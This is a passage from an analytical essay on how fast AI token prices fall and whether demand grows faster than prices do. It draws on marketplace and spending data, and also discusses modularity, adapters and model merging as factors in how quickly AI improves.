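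Competition has increased. Du dates a break in the price trend to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's original price, and DeepSeek offered V2 at $0.14. OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in about three years. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that suppliers with spare capacity are selling tokens below marginal cost (the cost of producing one more token) to gain customers. If so, some current prices are temporary.

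Open-weight models help separate costs from profit margins. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to them, and more than 20 companies serve some of them, so prices should stay fairly close to the cost of running them. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year among open-weight models and 5.3-fold among all models. On a mathematics test, the figures were 4.7 and 11.7. They attribute the difference to competition, which would account for a factor of about 1.2 on the first test and 2.5 on the second. Most of the rest comes from better methods, which cut costs about threefold a year on both tests.

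This is good evidence that most of the decline reflects lower costs rather than subsidy, but the confidence intervals are wide, and a company selling access to an open-weight model can also accept losses for a while. A laboratory's overall losses do not show that it sells tokens below the cost of producing them, because it also has to pay for research and training.

### Cheaper tokens and more expensive chips in 2026

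In 2026, the price of tokens fell sharply while the price of renting AI chips rose. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data had fallen 54% by October from its May peak of $2.07 per million tokens. Another index, based by the payments company Ramp on businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, was down 48% from its February peak.

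These indexes track the average price customers pay, which can fall even if no seller changes its prices. If new input costs $2 per million tokens and cached input costs $0.20, raising the cached share from 20% to 80% lowers the average from $1.64 to $0.56. Among the causes of the decline, Phillips cites AI agents' heavy reuse of stored text, price cuts, and customers moving to cheaper open-weight models. The indexes are therefore compatible with Zhu's finding that list prices for a given ability did not fall in the first seven months of the year. Zhu's data leave out discounts and caching.

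The cost of a token depends on both the rent for a chip and the number of tokens the chip can produce. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. On those figures, rent per unit of computing capacity could rise by almost 80% without making the work more expensive to supply. Rising rents do put pressure on margins, but they are not enough to support the conclusion Phillips (2026) draws from them in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that AI companies' costs exceed what they can charge by a growing amount.

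The rise in rents still matters for the comparison with semiconductors. Chips keep improving, but their owners can charge more to rent them out when demand outgrows what factories can supply. Any fall in AI prices then has to come from better methods, which must also offset the higher rents.

### Does use make AI cheaper?

An experience curve requires costs to fall with cumulative output. Zhang and colleagues' data allow a rough test. OpenRouter's volume grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, an increase of almost 14,000-fold, or about 13.7 doublings. If growth was fairly steady, cumulative use doubled about as many times. A price that falls 71% a year drops 27-fold over the same period. The saving per doubling is then

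1 − 27^(−1/13.7) ≈ 21%

That is almost exactly the learning rate usually reported for solar panels, but the match is probably a coincidence. Using Epoch AI's 13-fold yearly fall instead gives a learning rate of 39%, and using Zhu's 40% yearly fall gives 9%. OpenRouter is only a small part of the market, although Zhang and colleagues note that its volume grew no faster than the number of tokens Google reports processing.

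The larger difficulty is that use and time rose together, as they did for most of the technologies Nagy and colleagues studied, so a steady yearly decline in price would fit the data as well as a decline that depended on experience. The two explanations would give very different forecasts if growth slowed. If use only doubled each year, a price that depended on time would keep falling 71% a year, while one that depended on experience would fall 21%.

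The timing of the price cuts suggests that something other than simple experience drives them. AI models can serve trillions of tokens without a change in list price, and the price of ability drops when a new model appears. Zhu's index also stayed flat for seven months in 2026 while use kept growing rapidly. Experience may still contribute indirectly, because laboratories learn from customers and spend their revenue on developing the next model. In that case, the price would depend on how much research the revenue funds and how well that research goes, so selling more tokens would not automatically lower it.

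### Comparison with semiconductors

Even the slowest of the quality-adjusted estimates, Zhu's 40% a year, is within the 31% to 47% a year that Nordhaus found for computing. At 71% a year, AI is getting cheaper considerably faster than computing did. Roodman and Bye calculate that Epoch AI's 13-fold rate is six times as fast as the decline in the cost of compute and four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing. They appear to be comparing logarithmic rates, on which a 100-fold fall in price is twice as fast as a 10-fold fall over the same period.

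Price statistics for the two industries also share a weakness. Zhu cites research showing that an official American index understated the fall in microprocessor prices once manufacturers stopped cutting the prices of older chips. The index followed existing products, so it largely missed the savings from new chips. AI list prices behave the same way, with savings coming from new models rather than from price cuts on older ones.

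The main difference is how long the declines have lasted. A price that falls 30% a year for 50 years drops about 55 million-fold. At 13-fold a year, AI would need only seven years to match that, but the record covers about three, and it combines rapid declines for new abilities with slower ones for old abilities. Transistors kept getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades while doing the same job, whereas AI's average rate will stay high only if laboratories keep producing new abilities that start out expensive.

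## Whether demand grows faster than prices fall

Falling prices can fund further improvement only if they lead customers to spend more in total, as chip buyers did for decades. When AI prices fell in 2026, users responded by using far more tokens. But by autumn, growth in their spending had slowed sharply, according to two large datasets from the model marketplace OpenRouter and the payments company Ramp.

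### Why one is the dividing line

The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays constant at ε, quantity Q and revenue R depend on price P as follows:

Q ∝ P^(−ε)

R = P × Q ∝ P^(1−ε)

Growing use doesn't show that an industry is earning more. Suppose a seller halves its price. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, it sells 2.8 times as much and its revenue rises 41%. With an elasticity of 1, it sells twice as much and its revenue stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, it sells 41% more, but its revenue falls 29%.

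The same threshold applies to the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases the total amount consumed. In the original case, recounted in Fortune (2026), the economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned far more coal after James Watt's steam engine reduced the amount needed for each task. An engine that is twice as efficient needs half the coal for the same work, so coal consumption rises only if people want more than twice as much work. In AI, tokens correspond to the work, and compute or money corresponds to the coal. Rising token use therefore shows only that demand responds to price, though people often cite it as proof of the paradox.

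### Chips and travel

A rough elasticity can be calculated from any two dates:

ε = ln(Q₂/Q₁) / ln(P₁/P₂) = 1 + ln(R₂/R₁) / ln(P₁/P₂)

The apparent elasticity exceeds 1 whenever revenue grows while prices fall, as the second form shows. Worldwide chip sales rose from about $50 billion in 1990 to $204 billion in 2000 and about $630 billion in 2024. If the price of a transistor fell 30% a year throughout, the apparent elasticity was about 1.4 in the 1990s and 1.1 from 2000 to 2024.

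These figures reflect rising world incomes as well as falling prices. After 2000, chip sales grew only about as fast as the world economy, so cheaper transistors may have done little to raise the share of income spent on chips. The evidence that cheaper chips brought in more money is therefore much stronger for the 20th century than for the 21st. Artificial light is a more extreme case. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, describes a 25,000-fold rise in its use while spending on it stayed flat as a share of the economy.

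Falling prices brought chips into new products, from desktop computers to phones to washing machines, and most of those chips run without anyone monitoring them.

People in many countries spend an average of a little over an hour a day traveling, according to surveys. Individuals differ widely, and researchers dispute how constant the average is, but it has changed far less than the speed of vehicles. People have mostly used faster vehicles to go farther in the same time.

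Each doubling of a plane's speed also saves less time than the one before. A 6,000-kilometer flight takes 6 hours 40 minutes at 900 kilometers an hour. Doubling the speed saves 3 hours 20 minutes, and doubling it again saves half as much. The time spent getting to the airport and waiting there stays the same. Passengers therefore have less reason to pay for each doubling, while drag makes each one harder to achieve.

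### When only one product gets cheaper

How customers respond to one product's price is much easier to measure than how they respond when everything gets cheaper, and the two responses can differ greatly. Suppose a model accounts for 100 of the 1,000 units sold in a market, and its price falls by 10%. Its sales rise to 112 units, with nine of the extra units coming from rivals and three from new use. The product's elasticity is about 1.2. But total use rises only 0.3% while the average price falls about 1%, so the market's elasticity is about 0.3.

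Demirer and colleagues studied models that several companies sell access to on OpenRouter, comparing day-to-day changes in those companies' prices with changes in use. They found elasticities just above 1. Differences in quality between models cannot explain this result, because each comparison is between sellers of the same model. The main weakness is that sellers may change their prices in response to demand, a problem the researchers say they could not fully eliminate.

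They conclude that the Jevons paradox is unlikely to hold for the whole market in the short run. A customer can easily switch to another company selling the same model, so a seller's elasticity should be well above the market's. If the seller's elasticity is barely above 1, the market's is probably below it. This applies only to the short run. New products kept chip demand growing, and a software company cannot design and launch one in the few days after a price cut.

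Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, tried to estimate demand over 27 weeks ending in February 2026, but individual models' prices hardly moved. Changes in a model's own price over time made up only about 0.02% of price variation. Lisk therefore combined 53 models into 20 composite products, such as one company's flagship models, because their average prices moved more. This gave an estimated elasticity of about 0.78.

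That figure depends on how much AI use happens outside OpenRouter, which Lisk had to assume. The main estimate treats half the potential market as outside. If only a third is outside, the elasticity rises above 1, to 1.10. A composite product's average price also falls when customers choose cheaper models within it. The method removes anything that affects all products in the same week, including a general fall in prices, so it cannot measure how the market responds to a general fall.

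Lisk's finding about switching is more robust. When one product's price changes, demand for other products of the same kind (open-weight or proprietary) responds about 15 times as strongly as demand for products of the other kind. Changing the assumed market size hardly affected this ratio.

### OpenAI's summer discounts

A clearer test came in the summer of 2026, when prices fell suddenly and steeply. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes a half-price offer on two new OpenAI models, Terra and Luna, from July 27 to August 14. OpenAI also cut their list prices on July 30, bringing the total discount to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna. A third model, Sol, launched the same day as the other two and stayed at full price, so it is a useful comparison.

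| Model | Discount from July 30 | Change in daily tokens | Implied change in spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 60% | 5.6× | 2.2× | 1.9 |
| Luna | 90% | 13.8× | 1.4× | 1.1 |
| Sol | None | 1.1× | 1.1× | – |

The implied figures are slightly too low because they are calculated as if the larger discounts had applied from the first day. Luna's use grew far more than Terra's, but spending on Luna grew less because its price fell much further. Sol's use jumped when its own half-price offer began on August 17, which is further evidence that customers were responding to price.

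Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. About three quarters of that gain came from other laboratories' share, and the rest came from other OpenAI models. This suggests a lot of switching, but a laboratory's token use can grow even as its share falls. Use of most rival laboratories' models rose during the discounts, though use of Anthropic's did not. It is impossible to tell how much of the extra use was new without knowing how fast rivals would have grown without the discounts.

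Usage after the offer is also hard to explain by price alone. Prices doubled when the half-price offer ended, yet over the next six days customers used 38% more Terra and Luna tokens a day than during the offer. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models during the offer were still using them, so a few large accounts must have been growing quickly. Those customers may have started with the discount, but they were evidently willing to pay full price once the models proved useful.

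### What the 44-fold rise in use implies

Data for a whole marketplace avoid part of the switching problem. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports OpenRouter's figures for the weeks of January 5 and November 16, 2026. Between them, paid token use rose 44-fold, the average price per token fell 83%, and spending rose 7.6-fold. The apparent elasticity is

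ε = ln 44 / ln(1/0.17) = 3.78 / 1.77 ≈ 2.1

If this measured the response to price, halving the price would more than double spending. Similar calculations give very different answers. Tunguz reports an elasticity of 4.3 for businesses that use Ramp, based on an 11.1-fold rise in tokens and a 43% fall in price. But spending rose only 4.7-fold, which implies a price fall of 58% and an elasticity of about 2.8. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) compares a 330-fold rise in Google's token use over two years with prices that fell almost as fast, which would put the elasticity only a little above 1.

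All these calculations treat growth that had other causes as a response to price. Models became more capable, more people learned to use them, and OpenRouter attracted customers from elsewhere. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant in 2025 while use grew rapidly. For that year, the formula would divide a large rise in use by almost no change in price, giving an enormous but meaningless elasticity.

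The extra growth can be separated out if one knows A, the factor by which use would have grown at unchanged prices:

Q₂/Q₁ = A × (P₁/P₂)^ε

Multiplying both sides by the change in price shows that falling prices raised spending only if spending grew by a factor of more than A, the factor by which use would have grown without cheaper tokens. For OpenRouter in 2026, the break-even value of A is therefore 7.6. If use would have grown fourfold without cheaper tokens, the elasticity was about 1.4, and lower prices raised spending. If it would have grown tenfold, the elasticity was about 0.8, and lower prices reduced spending.

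Lisk's data give a rough estimate of A. Weekly use rose 3.06-fold between late August 2025 and late February 2026, when the prices of individual models hardly moved. At that pace, use would grow about sevenfold over the 45 weeks from January to November, which would give an elasticity of about 1.04. The estimate is rough because the earlier growth included some cheaper new models and might not have continued. But it shows how little evidence there is that the true elasticity is as high as 2.

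Software agents distort the calculation further. An agent usually resends its earlier instructions, files and results at every step, mostly as stored text billed at a lower rate, so it uses many more tokens at a lower average price. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the average agent request at 86,200 tokens in October, compared with about 3,500 for a request that appears to come from a person. In November the average price per million tokens was $0.12 for agents and $0.41 for people.

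If a customer replaces one typical human request with one typical agent request at those prices, token use rises almost 25-fold, the average price falls 71% and spending rises about sevenfold. The formula gives an elasticity of 2.6, although no seller has changed a price. On OpenRouter, agents' share of tokens rose from 19% in December 2025 to 79% in November 2026, so this effect must account for much of the apparent response of demand to falling prices.

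Customers also moved to cheaper models. Tunguz (2025) argued from OpenRouter's 2025 data that large price differences did not fully shift demand, because customers with important work kept paying for proprietary models. In 2026 the open-weight share of tokens rose from 31% to 78%. Proprietary models still took nearly three quarters of spending, so most of the money still went to sellers whose customers care about more than price.

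### The slowdown in spending

In a November analysis, OpenRouter estimated the elasticity at 5.5 in the second quarter, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth through November 16, according to EconoTimes. In the latest four weeks, paid token use was 39% higher than in the previous four, while spending did not grow, which implies an elasticity of almost exactly 1.

Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, describes the elasticity as falling closer to zero, which confuses it with the growth of spending. If the elasticity were near zero, cheaper tokens would hardly have raised use, and spending would have fallen almost as fast as prices. The fall from 5.5 to 1.2 also partly reflects how unreliable the earlier estimate was. Causes of growth other than falling prices were probably strongest in the spring, when agents were spreading quickly. Spending rose from 7.6 times its January level in the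 week of November 16 to 8.4 times by late November, so one flat month doesn't show that growth has stopped.

OpenRouter's figures leave out subscriptions and direct purchases from AI labs. Ramp's data cover a different group of customers, American businesses, but show a similar slowdown. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that these businesses' AI spending rose only 1.65% in October, while the average price per token fell 21% over a month. If their spending on tokens also rose 1.65%, token use grew about 29% and the apparent elasticity was 1.07.

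Anthropic's revenue grew much faster over the year, though it too has slowed. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) takes these figures from the company's filing for its stock market listing:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Increase on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.72 billion | – |
| Second | $11.56 billion | $6.84 billion |
| Third | $16.96 billion | $5.40 billion |

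Growth of 47% a quarter would multiply revenue almost fivefold in a year. But much of the third quarter's growth came from a high starting point in July. SaaStr calculates that revenue grew roughly 3–4% a month in August and September, which would compound to only 43–60% a year.

SaaStr blames the slowdown mainly on price cuts, which by one reading of the filing cost Anthropic about $600 million in the quarter. That would explain less than half of the $1.44 billion difference between the second- and third-quarter increases. Tunguz uses Anthropic to argue the opposite, citing a jump in quarterly sales growth from 48% to 132% after Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the cost per task in November 2025. But customers may have bought more because Opus 4.5 was also a better model, and neither episode isolates the effect of price.

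The slowdown matters more because a few customers provide most of the money. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses on Ramp account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If that group's spending stayed flat, everyone else would have to spend six times as much to double the total. In October the median business spent $16.32 per employee, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. Smaller customers could spend much more, but they would need new uses for AI.

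Kharazian told Phillips that the businesses using AI most are also slowing their spending most, but the monthly data are less clear. Spending per employee among the top 1% reached $9,873 in July, fell 13% in August, and reached a new high in October. The group is small, so a few large companies can move its spending a lot.

### Human attention and software agents

If AI only produced text for people to read, demand would eventually reach a limit, as it does for travel. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 160,000 tokens, which cost $1.60 at $10 per million. Once people were reading all they had time for, further price cuts would not increase use, and revenue would fall in proportion to the price. Longer hidden reasoning before each answer would raise the limit on token use, but customers would pay for it only while it made the answers noticeably better.

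Agents can use tokens that nobody reads, so reading time does not directly limit their demand. At the same reading speed, a person would need more than four hours to read the 86,200 tokens in an average agent request, and agents typically send requests 8.5 seconds apart. Most of those tokens are text the agent has sent before, so a request involves far less new work than 86,200 tokens of new text would. In November agents accounted for 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but 54% of its spending, which is still a large share of demand.

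People may nevertheless limit how many agents run. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked at when businesses on Ramp use their tokens. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of weekly use. Its share fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

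This is compatible with OpenRouter's large agent share. OpenRouter classifies accounts by behavior, such as how often they use software tools, and a person may be closely supervising an account that it counts as an agent. The two companies also have different customers. Their data suggest that agents have greatly increased the tokens one employee can use in an hour but have not yet removed the need for the employee. If so, token use is limited by the time people have to assign work and check the results. More reliable agents would loosen that limit, because one person could supervise more of them.

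### How to tell a pause from a ceiling

Chip sales fell by about a third in 2001 but passed their 2000 level in 2004. A few months of slow growth in AI spending are therefore weak evidence that spending has reached a ceiling, especially when prices are falling quickly. Customers need time to find more uses for AI after their bills drop.

Rents for AI chips also suggest that demand for compute has not reached a ceiling. Tunguz reports that specialized cloud companies raised rents 48% over the past year, even as the supply of chips grew. But laboratories also rent chips for training and for customers they expect to have later, so higher rents do not prove that current customers want to spend more.

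Completed tasks would be a better measure than tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so a customer has to run about 67% more tasks to spend as much as before. If heavy users made that increase within several months, the slowdown was probably a pause while they adjusted. If their token use kept rising but their completed tasks did not, agents would mostly be rereading text or doing work of little value, and any improvement in efficiency could reduce spending.

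Demand may also depend on whether new uses spread beyond programming. In October, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and their spending was below its summer peak. Customer support's share had grown from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. If several other departments followed, AI would be spreading across departments as chips spread from one kind of product to the next. Kharazian warns that customer support may suit cheap models, so it could add many tokens without adding much revenue.

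The most direct test would be for a marketplace to offer a random group of customers a discount on every model for six months or more, then compare their total spending with everyone else's. Discounting every model would prevent switching between models from inflating the result, and the comparison group would account for better technology and general growth. The experiment would have to count customers' purchases elsewhere, because existing work moved to the discounted marketplace would otherwise look like new demand. It would also have to last long enough for companies to build new products around the lower prices.

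## Modular recombination

Chips reached new buyers partly because engineers could put the same chip into many products without redesigning it. AI models are even easier to build into other products, because software can use them over the internet. Improving a model is much less modular than using one, because its billions of parameters together produce every answer.

### Stable interfaces in computing

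A design is modular when engineers can improve one part without changing the others. The parts meet at interfaces, which are fixed rules for how they connect. Computing has interfaces at almost every level. A logic gate, a small circuit that performs a step such as AND or NOT, treats any voltage near the top of its range as a 1 and outputs a clean 1 or 0. Designers can therefore connect millions of gates without small errors adding up. An instruction set lists the commands a processor accepts. IBM introduced a single instruction set for its System/360 family of computers in 1964, so customers could buy a faster machine and keep their programs. An operating system lets the same program save files on different kinds of disk.

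Another interface separates chip design from manufacture. A chip factory gives designers a set of rules, such as the minimum width of a wire and the minimum gap between two wires. A company that follows the rules can design chips without owning a factory. TSMC, founded in Taiwan in 1987, makes only chips designed by other companies, including Nvidia.

Physics makes this kind of separation easier for chips than for most machines. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, draw on a comparison by the engineer Daniel Whitney. To transfer as much power as possible between two parts, engineers have to match their impedances (roughly, their electrical resistance), so changing one part means changing the other. Chip designers deliberately mismatch impedances. A transistor's input draws so little current that connecting it barely disturbs the circuit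 that drives it.

Machines that handle a lot of power also produce strong side effects, such as heat and vibration, and weight limits often force one part to do several jobs. An airliner's wing, for example, provides lift and holds fuel. Chips have lost some of their advantage since the end of Dennard scaling, because heat from one part of a chip now limits how fast neighboring parts can run.

### How design complexity slows improvement

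McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a simple mathematical model of why modular technologies should improve faster. A technology has n components, each with its own cost, and changing one component affects d components, counting itself. Innovation proceeds by trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the cluster of d components that it affects.
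3. Draw a new random cost for every component in the cluster.
4. Keep the new costs if their total is lower than the old total. Otherwise, discard them.

In the simplest case, each new cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If an isolated component now costs 0.1, a new draw has a one in ten chance of being cheaper. If three linked components each cost 0.1, the three new costs must add up to less than 0.3, which happens about once in 222 attempts. With five linked components at the same cost, the chance is about one in 3,840. Improvements get rarer as costs fall, and this happens much faster in larger clusters.

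The chance of success is proportional to c^d, where c is the current cost, and the average saving from a success is proportional to c. Cost therefore falls by an amount proportional to c^(d+1) per attempt. Over many attempts m, this gives a power law:

c ∝ m^(−1/(d\*γ))

Here d\* is the design complexity, which equals d when every cluster is the same size. The exponent γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component, where the chance that a new draw costs less than c is proportional to c^γ. The calculation above uses γ = 1. With γ = 2, an isolated component that costs 0.1 has only a 1 in 100 chance of improving.

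| Design complexity d\* (γ = 1) | Fall in cost when attempts double | Attempts needed to halve cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2× |
| 2 | 29% | 4× |
| 3 | 21% | 8× |
| 5 | 13% | 32× |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024× |

This has the same form as Wright's law, with attempts in place of cumulative output. The row for d\* = 3 is close to the 20% learning rate common in real industries. The number of components has no effect on the long-run exponent, so a technology with a million parts can improve quickly if few of them affect one another.

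Real components differ in how many others they affect, so some become bottlenecks. A component can improve when engineers change it directly or when they change another component that affects it. The easiest route is the one with the smallest cluster. The component whose easiest route has the largest cluster is the hardest to improve, and d\* is the size of that cluster. As the other components get cheaper, that component makes up a growing share of the total cost. Progress comes in rare, large steps when there is a single bottleneck and is steadier when there are several, because their improvements average out.

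McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers do not search at random and can redesign the links between components, which the model holds fixed. The model still gives a good reason to expect modular technologies to improve faster, but it cannot forecast how fast a particular technology will improve without values for γ and the number of attempts, which are hard to measure and which nobody has.

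### Testing the link across technologies

In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), Basnet and Magee give recombination and modularity separate roles. Inventors combine existing ideas into new ones, which adds to the ideas available for the next combination, so the stock of ideas grows exponentially. How quickly a technology benefits depends on its design:

K_J = A_J × K / d_J

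K_J is the yearly rate of improvement of technology J, and K is the growth rate of ideas, which is the same for all technologies. The term d_J is the number of interactions, and A_J reflects how much performance changes with size, as when a transistor shrinks. If two technologies benefit equally from changes in size, the one with twice as many interactions should improve half as fast.

To test this, Basnet and Magee estimated interactions in 27 technologies from the text of the 100 most-cited patents in each. They counted six words that often accompany descriptions of conflicts between parts: prevent, undesirable, requirement, fail, disadvantage and overcome. Technologies whose patents contained fewer of these words per 100,000 words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), so the count explains about 31%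 of the variation in rates.

Aircraft had the most of these words and CT scanners the fewest, which is a reason to doubt the measure. A CT scanner is an intricate machine that rotates an X-ray source around a patient, so it should have many interactions. The words may partly reflect a technology's age, since inventors in a mature field have more old problems to describe. Basnet and Magee also had to drop genome sequencing, one of the fastest-improving technologies on record, because chemical formulas distorted its count. The result supports the theory only moderately.

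Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated how quickly 1,757 technologies improve, covering 97% of US patents granted from 1976 to mid-2015. They based each estimate on the centrality of the technology's patents, which is how often they lie on the chains of citations that connect other patents. They fitted a formula to 30 technologies with known improvement rates and applied it to the rest. The average estimated rate was 19% a year. The slowest technology, mechanical devices for removing hair and wrinkles, improved 1.9% a year, and the fastest, software for managing computer networks, improved 228.8%. All 20 of the fastest technologies were related to software.

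This fits the idea that modular technologies improve quickly, because programmers can divide code into parts that interact very little. But the ranking does not measure interactions, and the software rates are extrapolations. Magee's research group had directly measured rates of only 3% to 65% a year, and researchers have rarely measured software performance. Software patents may also be central because many industries use software, whether or not it improves quickly. The ranking is weak evidence about modern AI, because the data predate it and because developers train it rather than write it line by line.

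### Building with finished models

A programming interface (API) lets a program send text to a model and receive text back. Because most models accept ordinary language, a developer can replace one with another by changing little more than a name in the request. Agent frameworks, the software around a model that lets it work through a task, make it easy to compare models. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026) describes a software engineering test in which every model ran in the same framework. The open-weight GLM-5.3 solved 69% of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41.

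Developers can also adapt models. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, such as legal documents. Distillation trains one model on another's answers. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Tool protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol that Anthropic released in 2024, give models a common way to use databases, calendars and other programs.

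Open-weight models have made this kind of reuse very common. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, now hosts more than 3 million public models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced 1.86 million models there and found large family trees of models fine-tuned from other models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Qwen's share of new derivatives (fine-tuned and otherwise adapted models) rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. According to Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives in the summer, with about 180–210 more appearing each day. By the end of November the total had passed 170,000, in line with that rate. Alibaba counts more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026).

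Agents are increasingly doing this work. In September 2026, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new repositories (project folders) on Hugging Face. In the first nine months of 2026, agents, tools and related infrastructure made up about 20% of the new applications that could be classified, up from 3% in 2024.

Much of this activity makes models easier to use without making them more capable. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models and documents a growing layer of developers who adapt other people's models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those from a community that repackages models for personal computers received 16.4% of downloads, the largest share of any developer. DeepSeek received 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%.

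Most derivatives attract very few users. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of downloads. Still, companies do reuse the largest models. In the first seven months of 2026, most open models with more than 100 billion parameters that US developers released were adaptations of Chinese ones.

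Replacing a model is also less predictable than replacing a disk drive, because the new model accepts the same requests but may answer them differently. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) points out that faults in traditional software are usually reproducible, whereas agents act on outputs that vary by chance. Improving one component can even make the whole system worse, which *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) calls a correction cascade. Suppose one model overestimates delivery times by ten minutes and a second model has learned to subtract ten. If an engineer fixes the first model, the final estimates will be ten minutes too short until someone retrains the second.

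### Entanglement inside the model

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) uses the phrase "Changing Anything Changes Everything" to summarize the problem in systems that learn from several inputs. For example, a model that predicts house prices from floor area will give floor area a large weight. If an engineer adds the number of bedrooms, the model will reduce that weight, because the two inputs carry much of the same information. The engineer cannot improve how the model uses bedrooms without changing how it uses floor area.

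Language models are far less modular. In a standard model, nearly every parameter takes part in processing every token, and no group of parameters holds only chemistry or only French. Because a company cannot replace just the outdated section of a model, it has to add information about recent events by training the model further, which can damage other abilities, or by connecting it to a search tool. The search tool is modular, but it keeps the new information outside the model.

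If each parameter counted as a component in the McNerney model, d\* would be in the billions and AI would hardly improve at all. AI does improve because training calculates which small adjustments to billions of linked parameters would reduce the error, and makes them all at once, rather than searching by trial and error.

Researchers use experiments to improve the parts of the training recipe, such as the data, the network design and the optimizer. They can change these one at a time, but the parts still interact, which is why the savings in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments overlapped. A new recipe usually has no effect on parameters that already exist, so a laboratory has to train a model to test the recipe and train again to use it at full scale. Entanglement among the parameters therefore makes each attempt expensive, even when the recipe is fairly modular.

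Adapters avoid some of this retraining. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that modifies a model while the original parameters stay fixed. A 4,096 by 4,096 table holds about 16.8 million parameters. A common kind of adapter adjusts it with two 4,096 by 8 tables, which together hold about 65,500 parameters, or 0.4% as many. Users can switch adapters on and off.

But an adapter works only with the model it was trained for. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, Qwen 3 in April 2025, Qwen 3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen 3.8 in August 2026. A developer who wanted to use each new generation had to retrain the adapter each time, whereas IBM's current mainframes can still run many programs written for System/360 in the 1960s.

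### Mixture-of-experts models and merging

Mixture-of-experts models seem to divide a network into modules. Many of their layers contain smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so it needs roughly an eighteenth of the calculation per token of a standard model the same size. Longpre and colleagues found that use of such designs had grown sevenfold.

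In a mixture-of-experts model, the router and the experts learn together. Developers do not normally assign subjects to the experts, so each one learns to process whatever the router sends it, which may be a pattern of grammar or punctuation. All tokens also pass through shared layers. An engineer cannot replace an expert with a better one from another model, because the later layers have learned to work with the old expert's output. Mixture-of-experts designs reduce the computation each token needs, but they do not let laboratories improve the parts separately.

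Merging comes closer to true recombination. Developers start with two models fine-tuned from the same original, measure how each one's parameters changed, and add both sets of changes to the original:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the original model's parameters, θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the fine-tuned models, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each fine-tuned model's change from θ₀ to keep. If one model learned to write better code and the other to write better Japanese, the merged model may do both without further training.

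Merging works best when the changes are small and affect different parameters. If training on coding raises a parameter by 0.04 and training on Japanese lowers it by 0.04, adding both changes in full leaves it where it started and may weaken both skills. Merging usually fails for models trained separately from scratch, even if they have the same design. Two such networks may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging them combines unrelated units. Merging can therefore combine small improvements to one base model but not the best parts of models from rival laboratories.

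### Which level sets the pace

Recombination outside the model mainly affects how many uses people find for AI, and therefore how much demand grows. Advances in the best models' abilities depend more on training new models. The price of a given ability has fallen mostly when new models appeared. The leading open-weight models are also new base models, trained by companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, rather than combinations of older ones.

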